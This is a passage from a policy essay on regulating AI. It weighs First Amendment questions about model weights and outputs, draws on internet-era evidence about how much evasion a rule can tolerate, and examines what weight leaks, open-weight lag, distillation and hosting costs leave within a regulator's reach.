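Under current law, the case against treating weights as speech is stronger, mainly because both *Corley* and the Third Circuit ruling depend on what people use a file for. But a developer could try to meet Krause's test with evidence that researchers study published weights to learn how models work and share their findings in that form. That would be closer to how the cryptographers in *Bernstein* used code, though Kerr's padlock objection would apply here too.

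Legislators can act before it is settled whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they are, and argues that any scheme for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. Those protections could follow *Freedman*, with a deadline for officials, a duty on the government to justify a refusal in court, and a quick decision by a judge. They would make the regulator somewhat slower and less flexible, but the scheme would be more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights were speech.

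Mark and Scher also expect a licensing scheme for models to survive even if the First Amendment applies. They are much less confident about classifying AI research, which they describe as a classic prior restraint. To justify classification, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The plan that Andreessen says he heard from Biden's officials would therefore be far harder to defend in court than most AI rules that legislators have proposed.

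### What models produce

Outputs raise a separate question, because they are words that people read. The first prominent ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. A mother sued the company that ran a chatbot after her teenage child had conversations with it and died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the claim. The judge refused to dismiss the case, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

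The judge ruled on the arguments in front of her at an early stage of the case and did not settle that AI output can never be speech. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the point, according to Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*. Barthold, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, thinks the judge was plainly wrong. He relies first on the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If Americans may receive a foreign government's pamphlets, he argues, they may receive a chatbot's answers. He also argues that companies exercise editorial control, as a newspaper editor does, when they choose training data and set a model's limits. He concludes that bans on AI companions for children, or on AI systems that give expert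 advice, would mostly fail strict scrutiny.

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein reply that no human is speaking when a model generates text. ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, though OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about it, and its output can favour Paul over the other Beatles even when neither the user nor anyone at OpenAI does. They class models as tools for expression, which get weaker protection than speech. Mark and Scher would protect outputs as the user's speech.

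The two camps are closer in practice than they seem. The Lawfare piece accepts that a court should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government, and Barthold accepts that states have limited room to act. They differ most over rules that restrict, for safety reasons, what AI systems can say on subjects such as medical advice. Barthold's argument from the right to receive information has force there, because a reader's interest in the information does not depend on who wrote it.

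The argument has less force when a model acts. FIRE gives the example of an assistant told to buy a pair of vintage trainers. The assistant finds sellers, which is mostly a matter of information, and then pays one, which is a purchase. A law against unauthorised access to computers does not become a speech restriction just because an AI agent typed the commands.

### Duties to disclose

A rule can also compel a company to speak. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a summary of their training data, including its sources, its rough size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when they collected it. xAI challenged the law, and in March 2026 a federal district judge concluded that the law probably does not violate the First Amendment (Reason, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate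 First Amendment*, 2026).

The judge treated the summary as commercial speech, meaning information that helps customers choose between products. Courts give the government more latitude to require that kind of disclosure. The judge found nothing in the law's text to support xAI's argument that California was targeting training data to influence the models' opinions.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement in another California law that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism. Those reports would have made companies take positions on contested political questions. By analogy, a duty to publish the results of a specified safety test seems more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a duty to publish the company's view on whether its model threatens humanity. Neither duty restricts the distribution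 of weights, so the debate over whether weights are speech has little bearing on them.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some state legislators have tried to settle the matter by statute. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, requires any state government restriction on the lawful private ownership or use of computing resources to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This test is close to strict scrutiny, but a challenger does not have to prove that the restriction affects speech.

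The act itself regulates some AI by requiring risk management for systems that control critical infrastructure. As a state statute, it cannot limit Congress or federal agencies, and a later Montana legislature can amend or repeal it. New Hampshire legislators have proposed adding a similar right to their state's constitution, where it would be harder to undo. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a network of conservative state legislators, has promoted a model bill for other states.

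### Three rules put through the tests

Suppose three rules each aim to prevent somebody from using a powerful model to make a weapon. The first would ban publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The second would require developers to test such a model for specified dangers, and fix what they find, before release. The third would require a licence to export advanced AI chips. The table gives likely outcomes, since no court has ruled on these exact rules.

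| Rule | If the First Amendment does not cover the activity | Under intermediate scrutiny | Under strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing weights | Stands | Doubtful | Probably fails |
| Testing duty | Stands | Probably stands | Doubtful |
| Chip licence | Stands | Stands | Very unlikely to apply |

The ban is the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it stops publication outright. Under intermediate scrutiny, its weakest point is the threshold, which would cover harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and the government would have to justify restricting them all. A ban limited to models that had failed a test for dangerous capabilities would be easier to defend. If Paradis is right that weights are pure speech, even that ban would face strict scrutiny, so it would have to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored. He points out that restrictions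 have sometimes survived strict scrutiny in national security cases.

The testing duty regulates what a developer does before publishing, but it can still delay or prevent publication, as SB 1047 would have done for some open-weight models. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein compare this to a ban on open fires in a dry summer, which also stops protesters from burning effigies but does not target protest. They think such a duty would fail if officials rejected safety certificates without reading them, or deliberately set a standard that no developer could meet. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny here too, because the duty applies to language models above a certain size. In Montana, a state testing duty might face a similar standard under the Right to Compute Act, regardless of how a federal court ruled on the speech question.

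Mark and Scher place hardware outside the First Amendment, which makes the chip licence the safest of the three. An export licence for chips applies whether the buyer wants to train a chatbot or forecast the weather, and foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights to assert. A challenger could argue that chips are as necessary for training a model as paper is for printing a newspaper, and cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell on a few large newspapers. That argument would be stronger against a domestic rule that denied chips only to developers whose models expressed opinions the government disliked.

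## Step 3: Decide how much evasion the rule can tolerate, using the internet record

A rule can govern conduct, survive a First Amendment challenge and still achieve nothing because people ignore it. But a rule can also work when some people evade it, as laws against theft do. The copying claim is that anyone can copy a weight file, so some people will always get round a rule on weights, and the rule is therefore pointless. That conclusion requires another premise, that the rule serves its purpose only if almost nobody evades it.

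That premise is true of only some rules. A smoking ban in restaurants still works if a few diners light up, but one smuggled dog can defeat a quarantine that keeps rabies off an island. Judging a futility claim therefore requires knowing what the rule is for and how many evaders would defeat that purpose. Lawyers and activists had the same argument about the internet in the 1990s, and we can now check their predictions against thirty years of results.

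### The forecast of 1996

In February 1996 President Clinton signed a telecommunications law that made it a crime to post some indecent material online. John Perry Barlow responded within a day from Davos with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996). He told governments that they had no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". He accused China, France, the United States and others of putting up guard posts at the frontiers of cyberspace, and predicted that these would hold for a short time at most. One of his reasons was the modern form of the copying claim, that people could reproduce anything the mind created "infinitely at no cost".

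Barlow declared people's "virtual selves" immune to government, "even as we continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". That concession mattered because governments can still reach internet users in person, and most of them also through a bank account and an internet provider with an office somewhere.

Two lawyers, Johnson and Post (1996), made the more careful case in *Law And Borders*. They argued that electronic messages cross borders unnoticed and in volumes no government could inspect. American customs officials, they wrote, had generally given up inspecting anything that arrived by modem and checked only physical goods. They said filters would fail because "the determined seeker of prohibited communications" could make his connection appear to come from another country. They expected banking and securities regulators to lose control too, and doubted that Minnesota could apply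 its gambling law to foreign websites. They also thought such laws illegitimate, because if Minnesota may regulate every site its residents can open, Singapore and Iraq may do the same.

The argument slips from "evadable" to "futile" when it relies on the determined seeker, whom no filter will stop. Whether the filter fails depends on how many people are like him and on what the government wanted from everyone else. Johnson and Post had a separate premise about the volume of traffic, which doesn't depend on him, and they limited their forecast to "countries that hope to participate in global commerce".

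### The reply

Two years later the law professor Jack Goldsmith answered them in *Against Cyberanarchy*. He accepted that a state can't enforce its laws against most people abroad, only against those who have a presence or property on its territory, those it can extradite, and those against whom a foreign court will enforce its judgment. But it can make evasion harder or riskier for its own residents by punishing local users, requiring local internet providers to screen what they carry, or regulating the hardware and software sold locally. Some people would still evade the rules, but "regulation need not be perfect to be effective". For Goldsmith, the question is whether a rule makes an activity difficult or risky enough to reduce it to an acceptable level. He argued only that regulation was feasible and within a state's jurisdiction, and took no position on whether it was wise.

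Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, had argued similarly. Stanford's *Lessig's Thesis*, a summary of his framework, explains that full compliance is unobtainable even in criminal law, so lawmakers try to shift how people generally behave. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, traced the distinctive problems of regulating cyberspace to its code, meaning the software and hardware that make it work. Engineers can change code, so evasion that is easy today may become hard. Lessig (1998), in *The Laws of Cyberspace*, thought that cyberspace might become the most regulated space people had ever known.

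Goldsmith and Tim Wu developed the argument in a 2006 book, *Who Controls the Internet?*, drawing on a decade of cases, the best known of which began in Paris.

### Yahoo and the French court

In 2000, a French anti-racism group and a French Jewish students' group sued Yahoo because its American site let people in France view auctions of Nazi memorabilia, which is illegal to display there. In May, Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to make the auctions inaccessible from France. Yahoo objected that this was technically impossible and that American courts would not enforce the order because of the First Amendment.

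The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) shows how the judge tested the technical objection. He consulted a panel of experts that included Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols. Every computer online has a numerical address, and access providers assign these from blocks that somebody can often trace to a country. An association of French providers told the panel that 20.57% of connections went through providers whose addresses did not look French. According to a survey, the association's members served 87% of people who connected from home. Together these figures give:

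0.87 × (1 − 0.2057) ≈ 0.69

The experts estimated that Yahoo could identify and filter about 70% of French users. The rest included employees on some corporate networks, people who used anonymising sites, and AOL customers, whose addresses appeared to be in Virginia. The experts suggested asking these users to declare their nationality. They also pointed out that Yahoo already showed visitors from France advertisements in French, so it could evidently tell where many of them were.

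In November the judge confirmed his order. Yahoo had to combine address filtering with ten keywords and users' own statements of where they were, which Out-Law News said should block the majority of French users. UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, reports that Yahoo had three months to comply and made changes as a result. In January 2001 the company stopped accepting Nazi items on its auction sites altogether. It also sued in California, where a federal district court ruled in its favour, according to *LICRA v. Yahoo! and Regulation of Online Content* (2003). Media Coalition, an American free-speech group, reports that an appeals court reversed that decision in 2006.

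The French law was about public display, so the filter was good enough for that purpose even though it missed 30% of users, accepted whatever location they gave, and would not have stopped a determined collector. The case is most informative about companies with something to lose in the country that makes the rule. Yahoo had a French subsidiary, whereas a hobbyist in Ohio with no property in France could have ignored the judge.

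The outcome also went further than the court required, because Americans lost the auctions too. Goldsmith describes an earlier example from December 1995, when the Bavarian justice ministry threatened to prosecute the online service CompuServe over discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not then block the groups in Germany alone, so it blocked them for all its customers worldwide. Critics of internet regulation often told this story, and it is a good reason to worry about one country setting rules for everyone, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that such rules have no effect.

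### Cutting off payment

Spam seems to strongly support the futility claim, since it is cheap to send and its senders can be anywhere. In 2011 Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues studied spam as a business in *Click Trajectories*, looking for its weakest point. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months and focused on sites selling medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. They made more than 100 purchases to find out who took the money. One advertisement for Viagra led to a domain registered in Russia, a name server in China, a web server in Brazil and a payment page in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the payment, and the pills arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

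No single government could police that chain. But three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

The banks were a weak point partly because of their large share and partly because they were hard to replace. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the domains, but the sellers could buy new domains for less than a dollar each and rent a thousand hijacked computers in Asia for $5 to $10. Opening a new merchant account, which a shop needs to take card payments, took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. Levchenko and colleagues therefore judged each possible intervention by what the sellers would pay to replace the lost resource, plus the sales they would miss in the meantime. The researchers kept ordering from the main sellers for four months. Many sellers had changed banks by then, but the researchers had already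 seen all but one of the banks they used.

Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned against expecting too much, because spammers had recovered from earlier setbacks and much spam didn't sell anything directly. It also reported that the Norwegian parent of one of the three, a Latvian bank, had already dropped the customer involved.

Some of the same researchers then continued buying medicines and software for about two years, and completed 429 orders from 40 sales networks. During that time, owners of drug and software brands began making test purchases themselves and reporting the sellers' merchant accounts to the card networks, which could fine the banks. The researchers compared what happened after an account stopped working, depending on whether a brand owner had complained about it:

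| The seller's next order | 185 accounts without a complaint | 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | About 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 21% |

The brand owners chose whom to report, so this was not an experiment. The last row also shows that complaints alone rarely put a seller out of business. But a forced move could be expensive for the seller, because banks often kept its deposit, which could exceed $1 million.

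The most damaging campaign came from a large software maker, which went after all of the counterfeit software networks and attacked each new account as it appeared. Two networks survived by dropping that company's products and continuing to sell counterfeits of other companies' software, although one participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all of the networks had closed.

The pharmacies kept evading the rules, but it cost them money. They phoned customers or demanded identity documents to catch brand owners' test buyers, which also scared off genuine customers. One marketer complained that only about a tenth of his orders were going through. Many sellers also disguised their transactions as groceries or cosmetics, although they risked large fines if the card networks noticed.

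*Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that payment pressure could also limit services that knock websites offline for a fee. Google (2015) listed the action against pharmacies and counterfeit software among the successes of its academic partners. The company said its own work on the supply chain for fake accounts had made Google accounts 30–40% more expensive on the black market. Goldsmith's test requires that kind of result, but whether a 30% price rise is enough depends on what buyers do with the accounts.

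### Gambling and China's filter

Congress targeted payments to online gambling businesses in the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006, so that it did not have to pursue foreign casinos or individual gamblers. The act forbids gambling businesses to accept payments for illegal online bets and requires banks and card networks to try to block them. PartyGaming, then one of the largest online poker companies, left the American market almost at once, as did several others listed in London. Some rivals stayed and took over their customers. In 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of three of the largest remaining poker sites, alleging that they had disguised gambling payments as purchases from sham online shops. The law worked quickly on companies that cared about their standing with regulators and investors, but took longer to affect those willing to hide what they were doing.

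China is the most ambitious test of Barlow's prediction. The government filters connections to the rest of the world, blocks sites such as Google, Facebook and YouTube, and makes Chinese companies police what their users post. People can get round the filter with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country, much as Johnson and Post said they would, but most people use Chinese services instead. The authorities can tolerate this evasion because they mainly want to shape what the general public reads and to keep people from organising against them. China also became the world's largest exporter of goods with the filter in place, so joining global commerce did not force it to give up control.

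The filter's success undermines the argument that governments cannot control information because some users can evade them. It is not a reason for other countries to adopt the filter, which depends on surveillance and on punishing people for what they say. A democracy should refuse to do those things even though they work.

### Where the controls failed

The US government eventually relaxed the encryption export rules that Bernstein fought in court, for practical reasons. The rules were meant to stop foreign states, terrorists and criminals from using encryption that American agencies could not break. In the mid-1990s a US company that wanted to sell encryption abroad without a special licence generally had to limit its keys to 40 bits. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys, and a network of ordinary computers could try them all within days or even hours. Each additional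 bit doubles the work, so trying every 128-bit key would take 2^88 times as long, which is far beyond any computer.

That required foreign buyers to have no other source, but they had several. The mathematics was in print, and so was source code, as Karn's case had shown. Programmers abroad wrote their own software, including Eric Young, an Australian whose free library grew into OpenSSL, which much of the web later relied on. Foreign companies also sold full-strength products to customers whom American companies had to turn away. Between 1996 and 2000 the government moved commercial encryption off the list of military items, raised the limits, and finally allowed companies to export ordinary retail products with keys of any length after a review.

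The rules did have some effect while they lasted. Most people use their software's default settings, and for years foreign users of American browsers got weak encryption by default. That was somewhat useful to an agency that wanted to read ordinary traffic. But the people who worried the government most were also the most likely to look for something better. Some software still supported the weak export-grade keys long after the rules ended, and in 2015 security researchers showed that attackers could trick some browsers and websites into using them.

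Music is perhaps Barlow's strongest example, according to Wired's *It’s Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence*. Napster, which started in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. Because it kept a central index of who had which songs, record companies could sue it, and the courts forced it to shut down in 2001. Its successors had no central index. The record companies then sued thousands of individual Americans, but file sharing continued. Revenue from recorded music in the United States fell by about half between 1999 and the mid-2010s, partly because of file sharing and partly because customers could now buy single songs instead of albums. Revenue recovered when cheap legal streaming gave people a convenient alternative.

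Cutting off payment would have achieved little against file sharing, because nobody was paying. Similarly, a complaint to a card network could stop somebody selling pirated software but not somebody giving it away.

### What separated them

| Case | Who had to obey | What an evader needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi auctions in France | A company with a French subsidiary | An anonymising site or a false declaration | Yahoo withdrew the items everywhere |
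| Spam-advertised goods | Banks and card networks | A new bank willing to take the risk | Sellers moved, lost sales or closed |
| Online gambling in the US | Gambling companies, banks and card networks | A disguised payment | Some companies left, others hid for years |
| Filtering in China | Internet providers and Chinese platforms | A VPN | Most people use Chinese services |
| Encryption exports | American software companies | A foreign product or a free download | The US relaxed the rules |
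| Music sharing | Napster, then millions of users | Another free program | Sharing outlasted the lawsuits |

The controls that worked applied to a fairly small number of firms that had licences, assets or customers to protect and that people had to use repeatedly. A counterfeiter needs a bank for every sale, but someone who has downloaded an encryption program or a song doesn't need the supplier again.

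Evaders also need an adequate substitute. A foreign encryption program was as good as an American one, but a pharmacy that lost its bank might find no other that would take it. Evasion also depends on how much people want what the rule blocks. Many people wanted free music enough to learn a new program each time a court closed an old one, but probably few French users wanted Nazi medals that much.

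Six well-known cases are not a representative sample of internet laws. But they suggest that when somebody calls an AI rule futile, it helps to check whether people have to keep returning to a supplier. An open-weight model is like the encryption program, since nobody needs to download it twice. A hosted model is more like the counterfeit shop, because its users keep going back to a company that the law may be able to reach. A developer who needs more chips for each new model also has to keep going back to a supplier.

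### Harms that add up and harms that take one person

How much evasion a rule can tolerate also depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Some harms grow with the number of people who cause them. Suppose that *n* fraudsters use cloned voices to trick people into sending money, and that each steals an average amount *h* a year:

total loss = n × h

The French filter would have stopped about 70% of users. A rule that stopped the same share of fraudsters would prevent about 70% of the losses, and stopping each one helps, however many remain. The same is true of spam, fake reviews and most harassment.

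Other harms can come from a single success, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen. The relevant number is then the chance that at least one person succeeds. If each of *n* willing people independently has a probability *p* of succeeding, that chance is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Take an invented example in which 100 people would use a model to build such a weapon if they could get it, and each would have a 2% chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%, which leaves an 87% chance of at least one success. A rule that keeps the model from some of them changes the result as follows:

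| Willing people who still have access | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 87% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 30 | 45% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 5 | 10% |

Stopping half of the 100 people reduces the risk by only about a quarter, and a rule as leaky as the French filter would leave it at 45%. But stopping 95 of them cuts it from 87% to 10%. Even if critics are right that the five most determined people will get the model anyway, the rule would still remove most of the risk.

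Legislators can also work backwards from the risk they are prepared to accept, *r*, to the number of evaders they can tolerate:

n = ln(1 − r) / ln(1 − p)

If each evader has a 2% chance of succeeding (*p*), a 10% total risk allows about five evaders. A 1% risk allows none, because a single evader already poses a 2% risk. No rule on access is likely to be that tight, so legislators would have to make each attempt less likely to succeed, for example by controlling the materials.

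### When the arithmetic fails

The calculation assumes that the rule takes the model away from people who would misuse it. If they already have the weights on their hard drives, *n* stays at 100 and the risk stays at 87%, even if every law-abiding user deletes the file. A rule can therefore sharply reduce the number of people who use a model without affecting this kind of harm.

It also assumes that the people who evade the rule are no more dangerous than those it stops, but the most skilled people are probably also the best at evasion. Suppose that five of the 100 have a 20% chance each and the other 95 have about 1%, so that the average is still 2%. With no rule, the chance of at least one success is 88%. If the rule stops all 95 of the less skilled people, the chance falls only to 67%. The encryption rules faced this problem, since the government worried most about the people best able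 to find a substitute.

Evaders may share what they get. If one of the five posts the weights publicly, all 100 have access again. Encryption software and music both spread this way. One good program or one copied album could serve everybody, so what mattered was whether anyone evaded the rule at all. Chips are different, because an evader who smuggles one has only one to use.

The risk also grows over time. If the same five people try again every year, with the same chance each time, it rises from 10% in the first year to 64% over ten years. Delay may still be valuable if people use the time to prepare defences such as vaccines, and Judge Warren gave weight to delay in the *Progressive* case. But it is worth little if nobody uses the time, or if the next public model is just as dangerous.

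## Step 4: Work out what copying leaves within reach

The copying claim holds only after a developer has published a model's weights. After that, no order can bring them back, because nobody knows who has the file. But somebody has to train a model before anyone can copy it, and people who have a copy still need a computer that can run it. At every stage from training to use, regulation depends in practice on whether the government can find a person or company able to carry out its orders.

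### From training to use

| Stage | Who can receive an order | What the order can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer and the owner of the data centre | Tests, records, a delay |
| Storage | The developer and its cloud provider | Protection against theft |
| Release | The developer | Tests before publication, or no publication |
| Hosting | Companies that run the model for others, and download sites | Checks on customers, removal of the model |
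| Running a private copy | The person who has it, if the police can find them | Little for a small model, more for a large one |
| Use | The user, and any business the user needs | Punishment or prevention of the harmful act |

A leading training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the developer plans it well in advance, so a regulator can ask for tests while there is still time to act on them. The finished weights then sit on the developer's servers, where an order to guard them is demanding but realistic. Take a file of 1.4 terabytes, about the size of the largest open-weight models. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, copying it takes about three hours:

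1.4 × 10^12 × 8 / 10^9 = 11,200 seconds

If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the same theft takes 13 days, and security staff have a better chance of noticing it.

Publishing a model's weights removes most of these options. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) how the developer permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer therefore could not obey an order to shut down every copy, and the shutdown clause in SB 1047 covered only copies the developer controlled. The government can still fine a developer that skipped a required test, and the fine may affect what the company publishes next.

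### The LLaMA leak

Meta, Facebook's parent company, tried a middle course between guarding its models' weights and publishing them. In February 2023 it announced a family of language models called LLaMA and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then too many people had the file for removals to contain it.

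Cheap fine-tunes followed within days. In mid-March a Stanford group released Alpaca, made by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions and answers that the group had generated with one of OpenAI's models. The work cost less than $600 in total. The group soon took its public demo offline, partly because the model made things up, but the examples and the method stayed online for others to reuse. Hobbyists were already running small LLaMA models on laptops.

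The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of one of its customers posted a model that Mistral had shared for early access. In both cases the developer had already shared the weights with outsiders before they leaked. No comparable leak is publicly known for GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI kept to itself and its cloud provider. These cases suggest that a licence is weak protection once outsiders have the weights, but they don't show that unpublished weights always leak.

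### How far open-weight models trail

If developers can guard unpublished weights, the value of doing so depends on how soon someone else publishes an equally capable model. Researchers measure this lag by finding when a closed model, one whose weights are private, first matched an open-weight model's score on a set of tests.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

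AISI tested only cyber skills. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and also had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On the network attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did only as well as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. That gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI gives less weight to the network results because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether a model that stalled partway through an attack lacked cyber skill or the ability to plan that far ahead. It warned that the lag might grow, since two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April and open-weight developers had not yet matched them.

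Later results support the warning. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but well behind the strongest American models. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the American leaders by a wide margin, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months. Because these tests differ, the lag may not have grown since July, but none of the results suggest that it has vanished.

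A lag of several months gives a rule on closed models a limited but real use. Software companies can use that time to fix the flaws that the newest closed models find, before anyone can download a model that finds them too, but they need to act quickly. Epoch AI also reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 did this even though it trailed the frontier by half a year. The danger of an open-weight model depends on what it can do, and its rank is mainly useful for predicting what the next one will do.

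### Distillation

Even if a developer keeps its weights secure, others can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. Another developer sends the strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The Stanford group did this on a tiny scale with Alpaca. Companies also routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

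Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies had bought it from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. It said it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment details and other account data. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

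Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and outsiders cannot check the account data, which only it and its partners hold. The volumes also suggest that distillation supplemented ordinary training rather than replacing it. If each of the 16 million answers ran to 1,000 words, which is only a guess, they would total 16 billion words, a small fraction of the trillions in a leading model's training data. The answers could still be valuable because they were concentrated on skills such as programming, where good examples are scarce.

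Critics replied that AI companies were in no position to complain. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, described the accusation as part of a long dispute over where standard industry practice becomes fraud. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), by Mike Masnick, pointed out that the leading models all learned from whatever text their developers could collect, and that Anthropic had paid a large settlement to authors over pirated books. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the accounts were fraudulent.

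Masnick also questioned the evidence. In July 2026, officials claimed that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Masnick said that people he had spoken to could not see how, since Fable 5 had come out only in June and had been offline for part of the time. The timing makes it unlikely that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable 5, but Moonshot could still have done some distillation late in training. A company that already has the accounts can switch to a new model quickly, as Anthropic says MiniMax did. Nobody has published evidence that would settle the matter.

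For a regulator, distillation differs from copying a file because the copier has to keep querying the model. A hosting company can check identities, limit the number of queries, and look for thousands of accounts asking variations of the same question. But the comparison with the spam study is discouraging, because sellers of counterfeit pills struggled to replace a bank, whereas Anthropic's account suggests that resellers easily replaced a banned account. Anthropic argues that chips are the scarce resource, because a distiller needs them to train on the answers, and that distillation therefore strengthens the case for export controls. The first claim is plausible, but the second depends on how well the controls work.

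### What it costs to run a copy

People who say that a copied model is beyond control usually imagine it on a laptop. Whether it fits there depends on the number of weights, *N*, and the number of bits that store each one, *b*:

memory in bytes = N × b / 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each, but users can round them to 4 bits, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size and usually reduces accuracy only slightly. A model with 27 billion weights then takes up 13.5 GB and fits on a good laptop. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits each. A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a user needs at least 18 chips to hold the model.

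| Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | About 14 GB | A good laptop |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | An expensive desktop or laptop |
| 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | At least 18 chips of 80 GB |

The real number is higher, because the chips also need room for the conversation they are working on. Such chips usually come in servers of eight, and three servers contain 24. If renting a chip costs $2.50 an hour, an assumption for this example, the three servers cost $60 an hour, or about $526,000 for a year of continuous use. A user willing to wait much longer for each answer could load the weights into a server's cheaper ordinary memory, so 18 chips are needed only to run the model at a useful speed.

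Most people therefore use a large open-weight model through a host, which splits the cost of the servers among many customers. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with $85 for the Anthropic models it used. An attacker who can't afford servers can still afford to use the model if a host accepts them as a customer.

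Governments can order hosts to refuse customers, keep records or drop a model. A host that runs the model itself can also see the questions users ask. A cloud company that only rents out chips knows who is paying and how many chips they use, but generally not what they are running, so ordering it to identify customers is more realistic than ordering it to police their conversations. Neither order affects the 27-billion-weight model running on a laptop.

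The line between the two moves quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics chip matched the performance of the best models within a year. If open-weight models of any size arrive 4 to 7 months after the closed frontier, and laptop-sized ones within 12, controls on hosts would delay access to a given ability by perhaps another 5 to 8 months. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different tests and years. Still, a legislator who relies on hosts should expect the rule to cover today's largest models for only a limited time, and to have to apply it to new ones.

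### What happened with image models

Image models have been public long enough to test rules that governments and companies made after the models were released. Stability AI, a British company, published Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in August 2022. Later that year it filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2.0. Many users disliked the results and kept using version 1.5, which was already on their computers.

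Hobbyists also learned to make small add-on files that teach the model a particular style or person's face. People shared them mainly on a site called Civitai, and many of the files existed to make sexual images of real women. In May 2025 Civitai banned all models made to depict real people, and told users that the change was a condition of its talks with new payment companies. Its card processor stopped serving it the same month anyway. The ban probably reduced the number of people making these images, because casual visitors could no longer find the models on the site. But users had saved copies, and they re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Payment companies had much less influence there because nobody has to pay for a re-uploaded file. The ban also did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

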